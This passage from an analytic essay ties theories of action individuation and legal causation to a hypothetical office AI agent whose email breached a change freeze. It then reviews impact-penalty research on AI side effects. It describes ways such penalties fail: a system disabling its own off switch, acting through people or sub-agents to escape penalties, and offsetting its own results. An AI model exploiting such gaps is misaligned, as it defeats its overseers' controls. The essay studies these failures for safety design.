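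The argument from causes is stronger. A defender of the coarse-grained view can say that the outdated directory caused one aspect of the email, that it had that recipient. Goldman replies that an aspect with causes of its own must be something particular, since nothing causes a property in general. The defender has then accepted entities as fine-grained as Goldman's but doesn't call them actions. The argument shows that anyone investigating Monday's mistake has to make fine distinctions between its features, but not that each feature is an action.

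Hornsby's *Action and aberration* offers the most useful reply to the argument from "by". It distinguishes the things people do from their actions. Raising one's arm is a thing that many people can do many times, whereas a particular person's raising of their arm is an action that happens once. When someone does one thing by doing another, they do two things, but Hornsby claims that their doing the one is the same event as their doing the other. On this view, "by" can express a one-way relation between the things done even though there is only one event. *By*, a linguistic defence of Anscombe's view, similarly questions the usual assumption that both halves of a "by" sentence describe actions in the same way.

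Goldman's reply to an example from Norvin Richards unintentionally helps Hornsby. Richards pointed out that Gerald Ford was the most powerful American by virtue of being President, and not the reverse, even though the President and the most powerful American were the same man. Goldman answered that being President and being the most powerful American are still two different states of affairs. A coarse-grained theorist can accept this and say that both states of affairs concern one man, just as several things done can belong to one action.

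### Whether the dispute is verbal

Carl Ginet preferred a view between these two but thought the dispute was merely verbal. According to Ulatowski, Ginet held that no other significant question in the philosophy of action depends on it, and that ordinary speech gives some support to each theory.

Goldman gives Ginet some support by suggesting that what Davidson calls a single action corresponds to a whole tree, or to whatever underlies it. If so, Davidson counts trees and Goldman counts the actions on them, so both can agree that Monday's call produced one tree with six actions.

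Pfeifer argues that a real disagreement remains. Davidson wanted to explain why "the AI agent sent an email to a contractor at 10:14" entails "the AI agent sent an email". His method was to read such a sentence as saying that there is an event with several features:

There was an event that was a sending of an email, was done by the AI agent, was directed to a contractor, and happened at 10:14.

If all of this is true, it is still true without the last two clauses. The method also works across sentences. "The AI agent issued a work order" and "it did so in breach of the freeze" can both be about the same event e. Kim suggested that Goldman's actions could serve as Davidson's events. Pfeifer replies that no single one could, because each is an instance of only one property, while Davidson needs one event that fits all the descriptions.

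The two sides disagree about what "it" refers to in "it was a work order and it broke the freeze", so Ginet is wrong if he means that they say the same thing in different words. But he seems right that the number of actions settles very little, since anyone who knows what the AI agent did, and which things it did by doing others, can produce either count. Bennett goes further in *An Analysis of the ‘by’-locution*, arguing that the concept of an act should not dominate inquiry into how people behave.

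### How people count when outcomes are good or bad

In his 2008 dissertation, Ulatowski tested Ginet's claim about ordinary talk, which Ginet had not tested himself. Ulatowski modelled his experiment on the work of Joshua Knobe, who found in 2003 that most people call a side effect intentional when it is bad, but not when it is good.

Ulatowski randomly gave 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes one of two stories about Smith, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern. In the first story, Jones tells Smith that someone has found a way to contaminate the water's source with a slow, deadly poison. Smith says he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay, and the people in the house die. In the second story, the people in the house have severe infections and the water carries an antibiotic. Smith is equally indifferent, and they live. Ulatowski then asked whether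 operating the pump was "the same thing" as poisoning the inhabitants (or, in the second story, saving them) or something distinct.

Of the students who read about the poison, 61% said the two were the same thing, while 87% of those who read about the antibiotic said they were distinct. The difference was statistically significant (χ²(1, N = 75) = 17.613, p < .001). Smith's movements and attitude were the same in both stories, so neither the theory that there is always one action nor the theory that there are always two matches what most students said.

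Ulatowski concludes, as he also does in a journal article (Ulatowski 2012), that no single account of counting actions fits people's intuitions in every case. He takes the results as partial support for the coarse-grained view, but that reading is hard to accept because 87% of one group rejected the view's answer. The wording of the question also leaves room for doubt, because someone who says that pumping the water was "the same thing" as poisoning the family may mean that Smith was as bad as a poisoner and have no opinion about how many events occurred. The evidence comes from one pair of stories told to students at a single university.

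If the effect is real, people who review an AI agent's conduct after an accident may be inclined to say that sending the email and disabling the room were the same action, although they would have counted them as two if the shutdown had turned out well. They can reduce this risk by writing down which descriptions matter before they know the outcome.

### What a permission allows

People usually write permissions before the particular action exists, so a permission has to cover a kind of action. Even someone who approves a single pending call approves it as their screen describes it. Monday's call both sent an email and ordered a change during a freeze, so "may send email" allowed it and "may not order changes during a freeze" prohibited it.

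On the coarse-grained view, the AI agent performed only one action, which was allowed as the sending of an email and forbidden as a breach of the freeze. A defender of this view therefore cannot simply say whether the action was allowed. This is not a contradiction. Hornsby notes that statutes prohibit things people do, and so do a company's rules, so an agent can do both an allowed thing and a forbidden thing in one action. But the permission must then state the description under which the action is allowed, or a reviewer must add one.

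The fine-grained view makes this easier to express, since each action on the tree has its own verdict. But software cannot carry out the permitted sending and hold back the forbidden work order, because there is only one call to execute.

Goldman cites the philosopher Holly Smith's suggestion that an action low on a tree can inherit wrongness from one that it generates. For example, uttering a sentence is not wrong in itself, but it may become wrong if the speaker tells a lie by uttering it. An action on a separate branch does not inherit that wrongness, so if the speaker's breath also frightens away a mosquito, the lie does not make frightening it wrong. In Monday's case, the breach of the freeze is a reason to block the call at the root of the tree, but not a reason to stop the AI agent from emailing contractors in general.

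The tree also shows what information a permission check would have needed at 10:14. The call's arguments included the technician's address, but the software would have needed another record to establish that the technician worked for a contractor. It would also have needed the company's rule about written requests to classify the message as a work order, and the dates of the freeze to detect the breach. No record could have shown for certain that the call would cause a shutdown, because the technician had not yet decided. A company can enforce a ban on issuing work orders during a freeze by checking such records, but enforcing a ban on causing shutdowns requires predicting the effects of a call.

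A permission can also apply under a description the AI agent did not know. If nobody had told it about the freeze, it was like Oedipus, who did not know that the man he struck was his father. The company might excuse the work order for that reason, but it would still have been a breach.

How a company counts actions also affects its record of violations. In an example Goldman discusses, a man kills two people with one shot. The man has done more wrong than if he had killed one person, and Goldman thinks the natural explanation is that he committed two offences by a single movement. Likewise, if the AI agent had addressed its message to two contractors, it would have issued two forbidden work orders with one call. An incident log that counted only calls would record one violation instead of two.

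But a log that counted every forbidden description of an action as a separate violation would overstate the number of violations. Someone who throws one punch may commit both battery and aggravated battery, and courts do not punish the lesser offence separately when it is included in the greater. Goldman's version is that nobody should be punished for both offences when they come from the same basic action. A company that forbids unapproved emails, and also has a rule against unapproved emails to contractors, could likewise record one violation when a single message breaks both rules, and keep the number of calls in a separate column.

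In *Action individuation* (2011), Maher proposes that actions are distinguished in the first place by what licenses them and what they license in turn. This captures something about the work order, which licensed the technician to switch off the cooling, while an email with the same words from a stranger's address would have licensed nothing. The proposal is less helpful to someone drafting permissions for an AI agent, who has to decide what to license before there are any licenses to distinguish the actions by.

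## Whether another person's free choice ends the action

People who say that the AI agent "disabled the room" are describing Monday's call by something that happened on Tuesday. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect in "Action and Responsibility" (1965), because a speaker can squeeze or stretch the description of an action to leave out or include its results. In his example, Jones turns a key and opens a door, which startles Smith so badly that Smith dies. "He turned the key", "he opened the door", "he startled Smith" and "he killed Smith" can all describe what Jones did with one set of movements.

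A speaker stretches the description of an action by including its effect in the verb, so that "Jones opened the door, which caused Smith's death" becomes "Jones killed Smith". Squeezing has a limit, since Feinberg did not think that "he raised his arm" could shrink to "he contracted his muscles". Stretching seems to have a limit too. If Smith's widow killed herself out of grief, hardly anyone would say that Jones orphaned her children, even though they would still have both parents if he had left the door shut. The obvious explanation is that the widow's own decision came in between, as the technician's did on Tuesday.

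### Hart and Honoré's limit

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré turned this thought into a rule in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, A drops a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, A caused the fire. But if the flames are dying when B, a stranger, deliberately pours petrol on them, B, not A, caused the forest to burn.

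The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by Michael Moore, explains their account in three steps. First, a cause must at least be a necessary condition of its effect. Second, most necessary conditions, such as the oxygen in the air, are only background, and only free, informed human actions and abnormal coincidences can count as causes. Third, such an action or coincidence causes an effect only if no other comes between it and the effect. B's petrol therefore makes A's cigarette part of the background.

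Lawyers call conduct like B's an intervening act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (du Bois-Pedain, 2021) quotes the rule for criminal cases that the later act must be "free, deliberate, and informed". The later person must also intend to exploit the situation the first person created, without acting in concert with them.

Hart and Honoré base the rule on how people talk about simple actions. In a passage quoted in *Causing Things and Doing Things* (Steward, 2014), they take the basic case of responsibility to be the direct handling of an object, as in "he pushed it" or "he broke it". They treat starting a fire that spreads under normal conditions as a longer-range version of this case. When the harm also requires another person's intervention, it is no longer "a mere extension of the initiating action".

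Honoré later added a defence based on personal identity, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out. Without such a limit, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible, and nobody could regard any achievement or failure as distinctively their own. This is a good reason to give the student a special claim to the result, but it does not show that the teacher had no part in it.

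### When the link survives

Moore's entry lists what courts in the English-speaking world look for before they treat a later actor as breaking the chain. The main conditions are these:

- The later act makes a significant causal contribution to the harm.
- The first agent did not supply the later actor's motive.
- The later actor is seriously at fault, usually because they intended the harm and sometimes because they were reckless. Negligence is not enough.
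- The later actor controls their own movements, and no threat, natural necessity or legal duty compels them.
- The later actor is a responsible agent, and so not very young, insane or very drunk.

The standard exceptions follow from this list. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint does not break the link between the robber and the loss, and a child who carries a parcel without knowing its contents does not break the link between the sender and the result. The exception for duty follows less clearly. du Bois-Pedain describes a police officer who fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a shield. The suspect was legally responsible for the death, even though the officer fired voluntarily, and carelessly enough to support a civil claim for negligence.

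One exception depends on what the first agent had to prevent, whatever the later actor's state of mind. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but the decorator was still liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. The company's change freeze is similar. It forbids the AI agent to order changes because people carry out orders, so a technician's compliance is what the freeze is meant to prevent.

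If the later actor lacks the knowledge or freedom to be responsible, criminal law may treat the first person as having committed the crime directly. The later actor is then called an innocent agent. In an English case from 1840, a woman who wanted her baby dead gave poison to the baby's nurse and said it was medicine. The nurse left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court held the mother guilty of murder, although she had expected the nurse to give the poison. Du Bois-Pedain mentions this case when discussing the adage that "intended consequences are never too remote".

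### Giving someone a reason to act

Hart and Honoré distinguished the way an email causes a decision from the way a spark causes a fire. They held that ordinary causal claims rest on rough generalisations, such as that sparks set fire to dry bracken. But the technician switched off the cooling because of Monday's email if the request was one of the technician's reasons, and establishing this requires no generalisation about technicians.

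They therefore set separate conditions for saying that one person induced another to act. The second person must understand what the first has said or done, treat it as one of their reasons for acting, and form the intention to act only afterwards. The first person must also have intended the second to do the act, unless the first was merely giving advice. Nobody has to prove that the second person would otherwise have acted differently, which is often impossible when someone had several reasons.

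Some kinds of influence are also stronger than others. According to the earlier encyclopedia entry, we naturally say that someone who threatens or deceives another person causes them to act. We are less inclined to say this of someone who advises, encourages or helps them.

### Four technicians

The effect of these rules on the cooling example depends on who is on shift on Tuesday. Here are four possibilities:

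- The willing technician knows that the disks hold the clinic's only copy of its records and that heat will ruin them, but switches off the cooling because the AI agent asked and the clinic's problems are of no interest.
- The deceived technician believes a sentence in the message that says the disks are empty.
- The technician under orders suspects a mistake, but the contractor has a standing order to carry out every request from the AI agent's address.
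- The hurried technician reads only the subject line, "Switch off cooling, room 4". The message goes on to say that some disks may still be in use and asks the technician to check first.

The willing technician fits Hart and Honoré's category of inducement better than that of an intervening act. The technician's choice was free, deliberate and informed, as in the clearest cases of an intervening act, and the English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams held that a person who chooses in this way replaces the first as the responsible actor. But unlike the stranger with the petrol, the technician was doing what the AI agent asked, so the AI agent supplied the motive and one of the conditions on Moore's list is not met. The AI agent's action was getting the technician to switch off the cooling, and switching it off was the technician's own action. If the AI agent had only mentioned the cost of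 electricity in a report, and the technician had used this as an excuse, the shutdown would have been the technician's alone.

The deceived technician's choice does not break the link, even if the AI agent took the false sentence from an outdated inventory and could not have known it was false, because the rule depends on what the technician knew. Whether the AI agent lied matters to the separate question of whether it used the technician as an innocent agent.

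Deciding which false beliefs count is harder. In *Field*, an English case that du Bois-Pedain discusses, a man who secretly wanted another man dead plied him with whisky. The victim knew he was drinking whisky and how strong it was, but not why his companion was pouring it. The Court of Appeal accepted that his decision was uninformed, and compared him to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to help. Du Bois-Pedain objects that the false promise made the swim more dangerous, whereas the companion's motive did not change the drink. By the same reasoning, a technician who is wrong about what is on the disks is uninformed in the relevant way, but one who is wrong only about why the AI agent wants the cooling off is not.

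The technician under orders acts deliberately and knows a good deal, but is not entirely free. How much the order reduces that freedom is debatable, since a contractor's instruction is weaker than a legal duty and the technician could have called someone. It matters more that the order was already in force on Monday, because the law distinguishes later interventions from conditions that existed when the first agent acted. Someone who strikes a person with an unusually thin skull is responsible for the resulting death, however surprising it is. The standing order was a similar weakness, already present when the AI agent sent its message. The contractor who issued the order also contributed to the shutdown, but did so before the AI agent acted, so issuing it was not a later intervention.

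The hurried technician's failure to read the warning was an omission. According to *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025), an omission can be a cause of harm in common law but cannot relieve an earlier agent of causal responsibility for it. If D stabs V and T fails to save V, both may have caused the death, and T's failure does not excuse D. The technician also switched off the cooling, which was an act, but an uninformed and careless one, and carelessness is not enough to break the chain of causation.

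Hart and Honoré's rule therefore connects the AI agent most closely to the shutdown when the technician is ignorant or careless, and least closely when the technician knows everything. This seems right for deception. It seems less fair when the technician is hurried, since the agent's message included a warning that would have prevented the damage if heeded. The agent acted better in that case than when it deceived the technician, but the rule treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the person in between.

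### Doubts about the rule

Du Bois-Pedain shows that English courts have not applied the rule consistently. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the court held that a man who supplied a drug was not a cause of the user's death because the user had freely injected it, although an addict with a craving is a poor example of someone choosing freely. In *Blaue*, the court held that a man who stabbed a woman was a cause of her death, even though she had made a considered religious decision to refuse a blood transfusion.

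*Wallace* is an even harder case. A woman threw acid over her former partner, leaving him severely disabled and in constant pain. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful, and received it. Both his request and the doctors' decision to grant it were deliberate and informed. The Court of Appeal still allowed a murder charge to go to the jury, which had to decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable that he would commit suicide because of his injuries. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

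Feinberg offered a different test in an essay on Hart and Honoré's book. He saw no mystery in one person causing another's voluntary act, and proposed that the more "expectable" the later behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. He also compared influence to pulling a trigger. If a slight stimulus makes someone act, that person's character mostly explains the act, but if it took an overwhelming stimulus, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied it. Du Bois-Pedain uses this comparison to argue that the causal link in *Wallace* was not broken, because it took the ruin of his life to make the victim ask for death.

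Feinberg's two ideas give conflicting answers about the technicians. One polite email was enough to prompt the shutdown, so the shutdown would seem to belong to the technician. But technicians usually follow work orders, so the shutdown was also highly expectable, and the link between the email and the shutdown would seem to hold. Expectability is the better guide here, because the technician needed little prompting because of the job, not because of character. du Bois-Pedain adds that someone who knowingly exploits another person's inclinations is not excused by how little prompting that person needed.

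Moore's objection is more basic. According to *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (Beebee 2013), he starts from the view that the causal concepts the law uses to decide liability should refer to a real relation that does not depend on what anyone thinks. He finds no such relation that a free choice could interrupt. The technician's decision is an event with causes and effects, and the disks would not have failed on Thursday without Monday's email, even if the technician acted freely. Moore thinks causation comes in degrees and "peters out" along a chain. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for someone to be reading an encyclopedia today, but its contribution is now negligible.

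This explains why remote effects seem to matter less, but it gives an implausible result for the email. If causal influence weakens with each event it passes through, a message that crosses a dozen mail servers should lose more influence on the way to the technician than in the technician's decision. Nobody investigating the shutdown would weigh the links that way. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, also complains that treating causation as a matter of degree gives counterintuitive results.

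Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, argues that the difference between nearer and more remote causes is objective. On this account, one cause is proximate relative to a second if the second affects the outcome through the first. The technician's decision is proximate relative to the email, but so is the mail server's transmission of the message. The relation therefore orders causes without explaining why a person should count for more than a machine.

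Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychology experiments support both of Hart and Honoré's principles, that people pick out abnormal events and human choices as causes. This is evidence that the rule describes how people think. Moore would reply that common opinion does not settle what caused what, any more than it settles facts about other natural relations. The reply is fair if the question is about the world, but Hart and Honoré set out to describe the ordinary concept of causation, so the evidence is directly relevant to their account.

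Sanford Kadish gave the distinction a different basis in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985). He argued that the law treats physical events as the results of their causes, but people's actions as choices they could have made differently. On this view, influencing someone is not causing their act, so the law needs separate rules of complicity for people who encourage or help others to commit crimes. Unlike the rules of causation, these rules derive an accomplice's liability from the other person's crime, and a prosecutor need not prove that the crime would have failed without the accomplice's help.

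Kadish's defence survives Moore's objection because it describes how we treat people when we blame them, and does not depend on any gap in the chain of causes. It is weaker as an argument that influence cannot be causal. Blaming the technician requires only that the decision was the technician's own, which it can be even if the email caused it. Du Bois-Pedain makes a similar point about the law, where the rules of complicity can modify the responsibility of someone whose influence was causal.

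### Whether blame stops at a free choice

Even if the technician's choice makes the shutdown the technician's act, it may not reduce the blame that others deserve. Michael Zimmerman argued along these lines in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985). He is among the critics of what Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, calls the pie model. On this model, there is a fixed amount of blame for each wrong, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the rest.

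Blomberg's own argument compares two cases. In the first, Stringer shoots Mouzone, knowing that the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer wants Omar to take revenge and again puts the probability of Mouzone's death at 0.8. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does.

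According to Blomberg, people who are to blame for an act because they meant it to have a certain result are also to blame for that result if it comes about roughly as they foresaw. Stringer meets this condition whether he or Omar fires, so he is equally to blame for the death in both stories. When Omar fires, he is fully to blame too.

One objection is that people are less reliable than guns. Omar might have given up the plan if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house, so Stringer's words were less certain to lead to the death than a shot would have been. Blomberg replies that the important question is whether Stringer could foresee the result, and that agreements and chains of command can make people very predictable. The technician under a standing order, for example, is nearly as dependable as a timer.

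The argument is convincing for people who deliberately use others, but it does not directly apply to the office AI agent. Blomberg's conditions for responsibility include awareness of the moral significance of one's act and a capacity for moral feelings such as guilt, and it is doubtful whether any language model has these. The conditions are sufficient but perhaps not all necessary, so an AI agent that doesn't meet them might still be to blame. They do fit a manager who sets up an AI agent so that its emails will lead technicians to shut down a rival's equipment. The technicians' free choices would not reduce that manager's blame.

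Compensation differs from blame because the clinic's loss is a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others must pay. A court may therefore have to split the compensation among the parties even if blame cannot be divided.

### Boundary or blame

Suppose two technicians receive the same message, which falsely says that the disks are empty. Both switch off the cooling, but one believes the message and the other knows it is false. On Hart and Honoré's rule, the AI agent disabled the room through the technician who believed the message, while the other technician's informed choice made the shutdown that technician's own. Yet Monday's call was identical in both cases and ended at 10:14. The rule therefore determines which later events can be included in a description of the call, not when the AI agent stopped acting.

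This rule suits the narrow view, but the extended view can also use it to limit which effects count as part of the action, a limit it had lacked. The man who kicked a cinema seat was not still acting on the day of the divorce, because the couple had decided to separate. But under this rule, whether the AI agent's action lasted until Tuesday would depend on what a technician privately believed about some disks, which is a strange way to decide how long an action lasted.

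The rule does not settle blame either. Blomberg holds Stringer fully to blame when Omar shoots Mouzone, while accepting that Stringer may not have killed Mouzone if "kill" excludes deaths that come about through someone else's intentional act. Verbs differ in whether they cover what a person does through someone else. Many people would say that Stalin killed Trotsky, although Ramón Mercader wielded the ice axe. Kadish pointed out that other verbs describe only what someone does with their own body, so nobody can do those things through another person, even an innocent one.

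"Disable" is one of the flexible verbs, so a rule that uses it can be unclear. If the company forbids its AI agent to disable equipment, the ban clearly covers a tool call that cuts the power, and probably covers tricking a technician into cutting it. It may not cover an honest request to a technician who knows what will happen. A ban on asking for a shutdown would cover all of these emails, whoever was on shift.

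## Limits that measure impact instead of bounding the action

A company that wants to protect its server rooms could compare outcomes instead of arguing about verbs such as "disable". It would estimate how the world would look with and without its AI agent sending Monday's email, and stop the agent from sending it if the difference was larger than the task needed. This comparison does not seem to require deciding when the action ended or whose act the shutdown was.

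Researchers developed the approach in the late 2010s for systems trained by reinforcement learning, mostly in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the problem with two breakages. A robot that takes the shortest path across a room may break a vase, and a robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but rule out the omelette. An impact penalty is more flexible, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. At each step the system receives:

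r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. The designer compares s_{t+1} with a baseline state, s′_{t+1}. The deviation measure, d, gives the distance between the two states, and β is the weight on that distance.

If β is too high, the system does nothing useful, and if it is too low, the penalty fails to restrain the system. Designers often start with a high β and lower it until the system behaves as they want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that this procedure may jump from a value at which the system does nothing useful to one that allows damage.

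### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It is 1 if the system is already in x, lower the more steps it needs to get there, and 0 if x can't be reached. The penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. Any irreversible change brings the penalty to its maximum, so it is no higher for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A permission rule that only separates reversible from irreversible changes has the same weakness.

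Relative reachability takes every possible state into account:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Breaking one vase rules out the states in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred rules out many more.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed, uses goals instead of states. The designer picks n auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. V_i(s) is the most reward that the system could collect for goal i if it started from s:

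d_AU(s; s′) = (1/n) Σᵢ |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|

This research is based on the idea that an action with a large impact makes many goals either easier or harder to achieve, as Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in their review, *Low-impact agency*. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages a system from amassing power.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a box stood between the system and its goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. A slightly longer route left the box where the system could move it again, though the exact starting position was still out of reach. The simple measure gave both routes the maximum penalty, so the system took the shorter one. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer route.

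### Three penalties for one email

Suppose the company gives its AI agent three equally weighted auxiliary goals: reading the disks, booking meetings and issuing invoices. Monday's email can affect only the first, whose value is 10 while the cooling runs and 0 if it stops. Suppose also that no correction can arrive in time once the email is sent. The baseline is the world in which the AI agent does not make the call.

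- If the company's simulation includes the mail servers but leaves out the technician's response, the cooling runs in both worlds. The penalty is |10 − 10|/3 = 0.
- If the technician complies with probability 0.8, the expected value of reading the disks after the email is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The penalty is |10 − 2|/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67.
- If the technician would have switched off the cooling anyway with probability 0.5, the baseline value is only 5. The penalty is |5 − 2|/3 = 1.

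With a task reward of 2 and β = 1, sending the email scores 2, −0.67 and 1 in the three cases, and doing nothing scores 0. So the AI agent would hold the email back only in the second case, even though the call is identical in all three.

Leaving out the technician's response implicitly draws a boundary at the technician's inbox. If the penalty instead allows for what the technician would have done anyway, it would be 0 when the shutdown was certain with or without the email, even if the AI agent had induced the technician to act, in Hart and Honoré's sense. The penalty measures how much difference the email made, which is useful for deciding whether to send it but doesn't establish what the AI agent did.

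The penalty also depends on which goals are listed. With 300 equally weighted goals and the same single loss, it falls from 2.67 to 0.027, and if nobody had listed reading the disks it would be 0. Even if the penalty measured physical change instead, someone would still have to decide which changes matter. In an argument that Naiff and Goel retell, a system might calculate that its work will slightly unbalance the Earth and disturb the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. The system in charge might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste.

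### What would have happened otherwise

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the system started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. The system could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touched the sushi. Under the relative reachability and attainable utility measures, it took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state. The researchers call this interference. An office AI agent with the same baseline would have a reason to stop technicians from retiring old disks.

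The inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the world with how it would look if the system had done nothing since it started. But it can produce offsetting, in which the system undoes the results of its own task. In another test, a vase was moving towards the end of a belt, where it would break, and the system received a reward for taking it off. Under several versions of the penalty, the system took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because it would have broken in the baseline. Similarly, an AI agent that had rescued files from a disk due for wiping might delete the rescued copies once it had its reward.

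The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the system had done nothing at the latest step only. This penalizes the system for each change once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in the box, sushi and vase tests when combined with this baseline.

Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

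Correcting a mistake can make the score even worse. Suppose that Monday's email can be corrected, and that at 9:00 on Tuesday the AI agent has one last chance to write to the technician. If it does nothing, the expected value of reading the disks is 2. A correction raises this to 10, and attainable utility preservation adds a penalty of 8/3 for the change to the penalty for Monday's email. A penalty on losses alone would exempt the correction. But when Krakovna and colleagues gave a system the chance to disable its own off switch, it did so under the inaction-baseline penalties that covered only losses, and not under those that covered any change.

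Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to distinguish the two kinds of offsetting. The system should not undo the consequences of reaching its goal, such as the vase being whole, but it may undo things that were only a means to that goal, such as the door being open. This works for tasks with a definite goal state. Many office tasks have none, and they leave such tasks as an open problem.

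Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If a system is driving a car along a winding road, inaction leads to a crash, so a penalty measured against inaction would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an AI agent had to renew the cooling settings every hour, its baseline would be a room full of ruined disks, and keeping them cool would count as a large impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a different reference point, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. That seems more suitable for an office, provided a human is available every hour.

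### How far ahead to look

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects entirely. When the disks fail on Thursday, they also fail in that day's baseline, because doing nothing on Thursday would not have saved them. The penalty for Monday's step therefore has to include Thursday's failure.

Attainable utility already looks ahead to some extent, but V_i assumes that the system will do its best for goal i from then on. As long as a second email could save the disks, the value of reading them stays at 10. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the system does nothing further. Krakovna and colleagues run one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline, and compare a weighted average of the values along each:

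RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) · (V_i(s⁰) + γV_i(s¹) + γ²V_i(s²) + …)

The state s⁰ is s itself, sᵏ is the state after k further steps of inaction, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later states count for less.

The length of a step then affects the result. Suppose that a second email could save the disks at any time until they fail, 72 hours after the call, and that the technician complies with probability 0.8. Along the rollout, the expected loss is 0 for the first 72 hours and 8 from then on. If the failure comes k steps after the call, the penalty is 8/3 × γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, it depends on the step as follows:

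| Length of a step | Steps until the disks fail | Penalty for Monday's email |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3 | 2.59 |
| One hour | 72 | 1.29 |
| One minute | 4,320 | Almost 0 |

A designer could adjust γ to the length of the step, but would first have to decide how much Thursday's loss should count on Monday. Turner's version measures impact at a single later moment, so a designer who chose a moment 24 hours later would miss the loss completely.

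The designer of an AI agent has to choose what counts as a step, whereas a gridworld's steps are already defined. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models over several steps, defines a step as ending with a reward or with a response from the environment that the system could take into account. On this definition Monday's tool call is one step, since the model receives a result afterwards. If each token were a step, the whole penalty would fall on the token that completed the call, because a model that stopped before then would send nothing. Using a stepwise penalty thus requires answering the old question of what one action is, even though the penalty can ignore how long that action lasted.

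Inaction rollouts also produce the wrong penalty for plans that take several steps. Lindner and colleagues point out that a system could jump but, in the simulation, could not prepare to land. Similarly, an AI agent might switch off the cooling for ten minutes while someone replaces a fan. The rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after its first call, so the simulated cooling stays off and the penalty is as high as for destroying the disks. Simulating the system's current policy would avoid this, but the penalty would then be correct only if the system carried out the rest of its plan.

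Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the system chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares it with inaction over the same period. A plan to replace the fan would then receive a small penalty, because the cooling is back on before the period ends. The compromise still misses harm that comes after the period ends, so a one-day plan that included Monday's email could look safe.

### Effects that pass through people

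If a simulation leaves out how people react, an AI system can avoid the penalty for damage by getting people to cause it. The AI Alignment Forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* presents this as one side of a trade-off. The other side is that a penalty covering everything people do makes the system "clingy", meaning that it has a reason to control people so that they don't add to its penalty.

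One commenter on the post replied that controlling people is itself a large effect, so a penalty on human reactions might instead lead a system to avoid undue influence. The cooling example partly supports this. A comparison with inaction counts only changes in what people do, so the AI agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown that the technician would have carried out anyway. It does have a reason to manage the technician's reactions to its own messages. That could cause problems, but it is less dangerous than letting the agent act through others without penalty, so a safety limit should count reactions.

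The post ends with the question of how to distinguish, without a value judgement, between a system that forces someone to break a vase at gunpoint and one whose action merely precedes a person's own decision to break it. Hart and Honoré tried to draw the same distinction with their rule about intervening acts. A penalty that counts every reaction doesn't need the distinction, but it treats an honest request and a lie alike if the technician would comply with probability 0.8 in both cases. An honest request that always works would receive a larger penalty than a lie that works half the time, so a company that uses such a penalty still needs a separate rule against deception.

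A similar loophole can arise in software when a system creates a sub-agent. Naiff and Goel report that a penalty on increasing the system's own abilities may miss the sub-agent's abilities if the system does not control the sub-agent once it starts acting. The penalty works better against a loss of ability, which creating a sub-agent does not hide.

### Removing the reason to use someone

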